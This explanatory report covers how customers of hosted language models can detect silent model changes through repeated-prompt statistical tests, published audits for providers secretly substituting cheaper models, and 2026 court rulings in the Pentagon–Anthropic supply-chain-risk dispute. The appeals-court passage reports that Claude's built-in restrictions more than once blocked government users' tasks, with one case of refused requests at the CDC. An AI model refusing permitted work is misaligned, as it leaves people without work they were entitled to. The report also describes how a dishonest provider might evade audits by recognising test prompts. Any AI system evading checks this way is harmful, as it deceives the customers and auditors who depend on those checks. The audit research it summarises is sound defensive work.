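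Under ETSI provision 5.4.1-3, developers "should" help system operators evaluate and respond to model changes, for example through preview access and versioned APIs. An API is the interface through which the customer's software sends requests. With a versioned API, the insurer could keep using the March version while it tested the June version, and switch only when it was satisfied.

The word "should" makes this a recommendation. ETSI is stricter with system operators, who "shall" tell their users about a model update before it happens. An insurer that counts as a system operator can't do this if its provider changes the model without warning, so its contract should require the provider to give advance notice.

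### Testing for a change from outside

The insurer can also look for changes in the answers. A hosted model may answer the same letter differently each time, so a single different answer proves nothing. The insurer has to compare many answers from before with many from after:

1. It chooses 20 letters and never changes them. Borderline letters work best, because the model will probably mark an obvious emergency as urgent before and after most changes.
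2. In March, it sends each letter ten times, spread over several days so that the 200 answers include the service's normal variation.
3. It decides how often it will tolerate a false alarm, say in 5% of tests.
4. In June, it sends the same letters ten times each with the same settings.
5. It compares the two sets of answers and raises an alarm if the difference is too large to be likely by chance.

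Suppose the model marked 120 of the 200 answers urgent in March and 96 in June. To find out how easily chance could produce a gap this large, the insurer uses a computer to shuffle all 400 answers, deal them into two piles of 200 and count the urgent ones in each. It repeats this thousands of times. The urgent counts differ by 24 or more in about 2% of the shuffles.

This result raises an alarm at a false alarm rate of 5% but not at 1%, so the insurer has to set the rate before it sees the June answers.

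The total number of "urgent" answers can stay the same even if the model has changed, for example if it now answers "urgent" ten more times for letters about theft and ten fewer times for letters about floods. The insurer can catch this by measuring the size of the gap between the two dates for each letter and adding up the gaps. It can then shuffle each letter's answers between the dates to see whether chance could explain the sum. Even then, a test with 20 letters will detect only changes in common behaviour, because finding a rare fault can take thousands of prompts.

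### False alarms add up

A 5% false alarm rate applies to every test, so the chance of at least one false alarm grows with the number of tests. The figures in the table hold if the model never changes and the tests are independent.

| Testing frequency | False alarms a year at 5% per test | Chance of at least one in a year | Rate per test that would cut this chance to 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly | 0.6 | 46% | 0.43% |
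| Weekly | 2.6 | 93% | 0.10% |
| Daily | 18 | Almost 100% | 0.014% |

A lower false alarm rate per test requires more answers. Suppose the insurer wants an 80% chance of noticing a fall in the share of urgent answers from 60% to 48%. It needs about 270 answers in each batch at a 5% false alarm rate, and about 735 at the 0.014% rate for daily testing.

Confirming each alarm with a fresh set of answers may be cheaper. If each test has a 5% false alarm rate, two independent tests will both give a false alarm once in 400 times, so daily testing would produce about one confirmed false alarm a year instead of 18. If each test has an 80% chance of catching a real change, the chance of confirming the change is 64% on the first day and, if it lasts, 95% within three days.

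The tests are close to independent only if the March sample is much larger than the later ones. With only 200 reference answers, an unrepresentative sample in March could cause false alarms all year.

A confirmed alarm shows that the service's behavior has changed, but not why. The insurer should look for a new model name in its log, ask the provider what changed, and repeat its March evaluation before it relies on the model for urgent letters again.

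### Published tests for substituted models

A provider could save money by sending some requests to a cheaper model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes how a dishonest provider might hide this by mixing answers from both models, or by recognising test questions and sending those to the advertised model. Test prompts should therefore look like normal traffic. The test in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) is designed partly with this in mind. It compares a service's answers with those from the tester's own copy of the advertised model.

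Such comparisons are difficult because honest providers use different settings. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, tries to distinguish these differences from the substitution of another model. The tester sends 200 prompts and uses their own copy of the advertised model to score how surprising each answer is. A different setting tends to shift the scores of all the answers, so the method first adjusts for a common shift. It then counts the answers that are still highly unusual and flags the service if there are more than an honest provider's settings would normally produce.

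The researchers tested 26 honest services that offered the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma-4-31B-it. They then simulated dishonest services by mixing in real answers from six other models. When a test used 200 requests and 10% of the answers came from a substitute, the method detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. Collecting the prompts and answers for one test cost less than $0.16, and scoring took two to eight minutes on a GPU.

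The results depended heavily on the substitute. These are the detection rates for Qwen3.8-27B with 200 requests, using each provider's default settings:

| Substitute | 5% of answers replaced | 10% replaced | 25% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another developer | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller model from the same family | 69% | 99% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from an outside host | 19% | 69% | 98% |
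| Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer's own platform | 0% | 0% | 7% |

The last two rows are for the same model on different hosts, so the hosts' settings presumably explain much of the gap. If a quarter of a customer's answers came from the previous release, the customer might never find out.

False alarms were rare for most services, but the rate reached 6.9% for one, which would mean between three and four false alarms a year with weekly tests. The researchers also ran the rank-based test and an older method called MET on short answers, both calibrated to tolerate the same range of honest settings. Neither detected any 10% substitution with 200 requests. The researchers had adapted both methods for the comparison, so the original versions might do better under other conditions.

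*API-TAIL*'s main limit for customers is that it needs the advertised model's weights, so it can't test services for Claude, GPT or Gemini models whose weights are not public. Customers of these services can compare today's answers with earlier ones, as the insurer does, but this can't show whether the earlier answers came from the advertised model.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026, two US courts considered how much influence a developer keeps over a model that a customer is already using. Since March 2025, the Pentagon had used versions of Anthropic's Claude made for national security work. In autumn 2025, it asked Anthropic to allow every lawful use. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk in early 2026.

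A Pentagon memo warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during military operations, which amounts to claiming that Anthropic still had custody of the model. The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) rejected that claim on 27 August. Anthropic had submitted evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it can't access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. An update requires a completely new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before approving it. The court ruled that the designation was unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism.

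On these facts, the Pentagon had more control than the insurer does, because its model stayed the same until the Pentagon accepted another one. The commercial version of Claude also has safeguards that can intervene during use. The government version has only a monitor, which can't affect the model and whose results Anthropic can't see.

On 25 September, a federal appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, upheld a parallel designation under a different law by two votes to one (*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, 2026). The majority relied on the restrictions that Anthropic builds into Claude, finding that they had more than once stopped it from performing government users' tasks. It also pointed to a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an ongoing military operation, which left the Pentagon unsure whether the model would work as needed.

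The California order describes one case of refused requests, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency was using the commercial version, and Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem.

The law in the California case concerns sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", while the law before the appeals court covers manipulation by "any person". The courts also drew different conclusions from the difficulty of predicting what a model will do. Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box" at the appeal hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The California court noted that the government had conceded Claude is no riskier in this respect than any other such model, which left distrust of the company as the only reason to single it out.

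Anthropic says that Claude is not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible. It describes its restrictions on these two uses as contract terms that it has no technical means to enforce. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, it argues that the ruling exposes US companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands.

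The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted on 20 November that the full court would probably rehear the case, because that court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

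An integrity check could address the concern in the memo but not the majority's. If the Pentagon or its host compares the deployed files with the approved manifest, a match shows that Anthropic has not altered them since approval. Any refusals that Anthropic trained into the model before delivery are part of those files, so the digests will match however often the model refuses. To find such refusals, the Pentagon has to test the model on the Pentagon's own tasks and repeat the tests whenever Anthropic delivers a new version.
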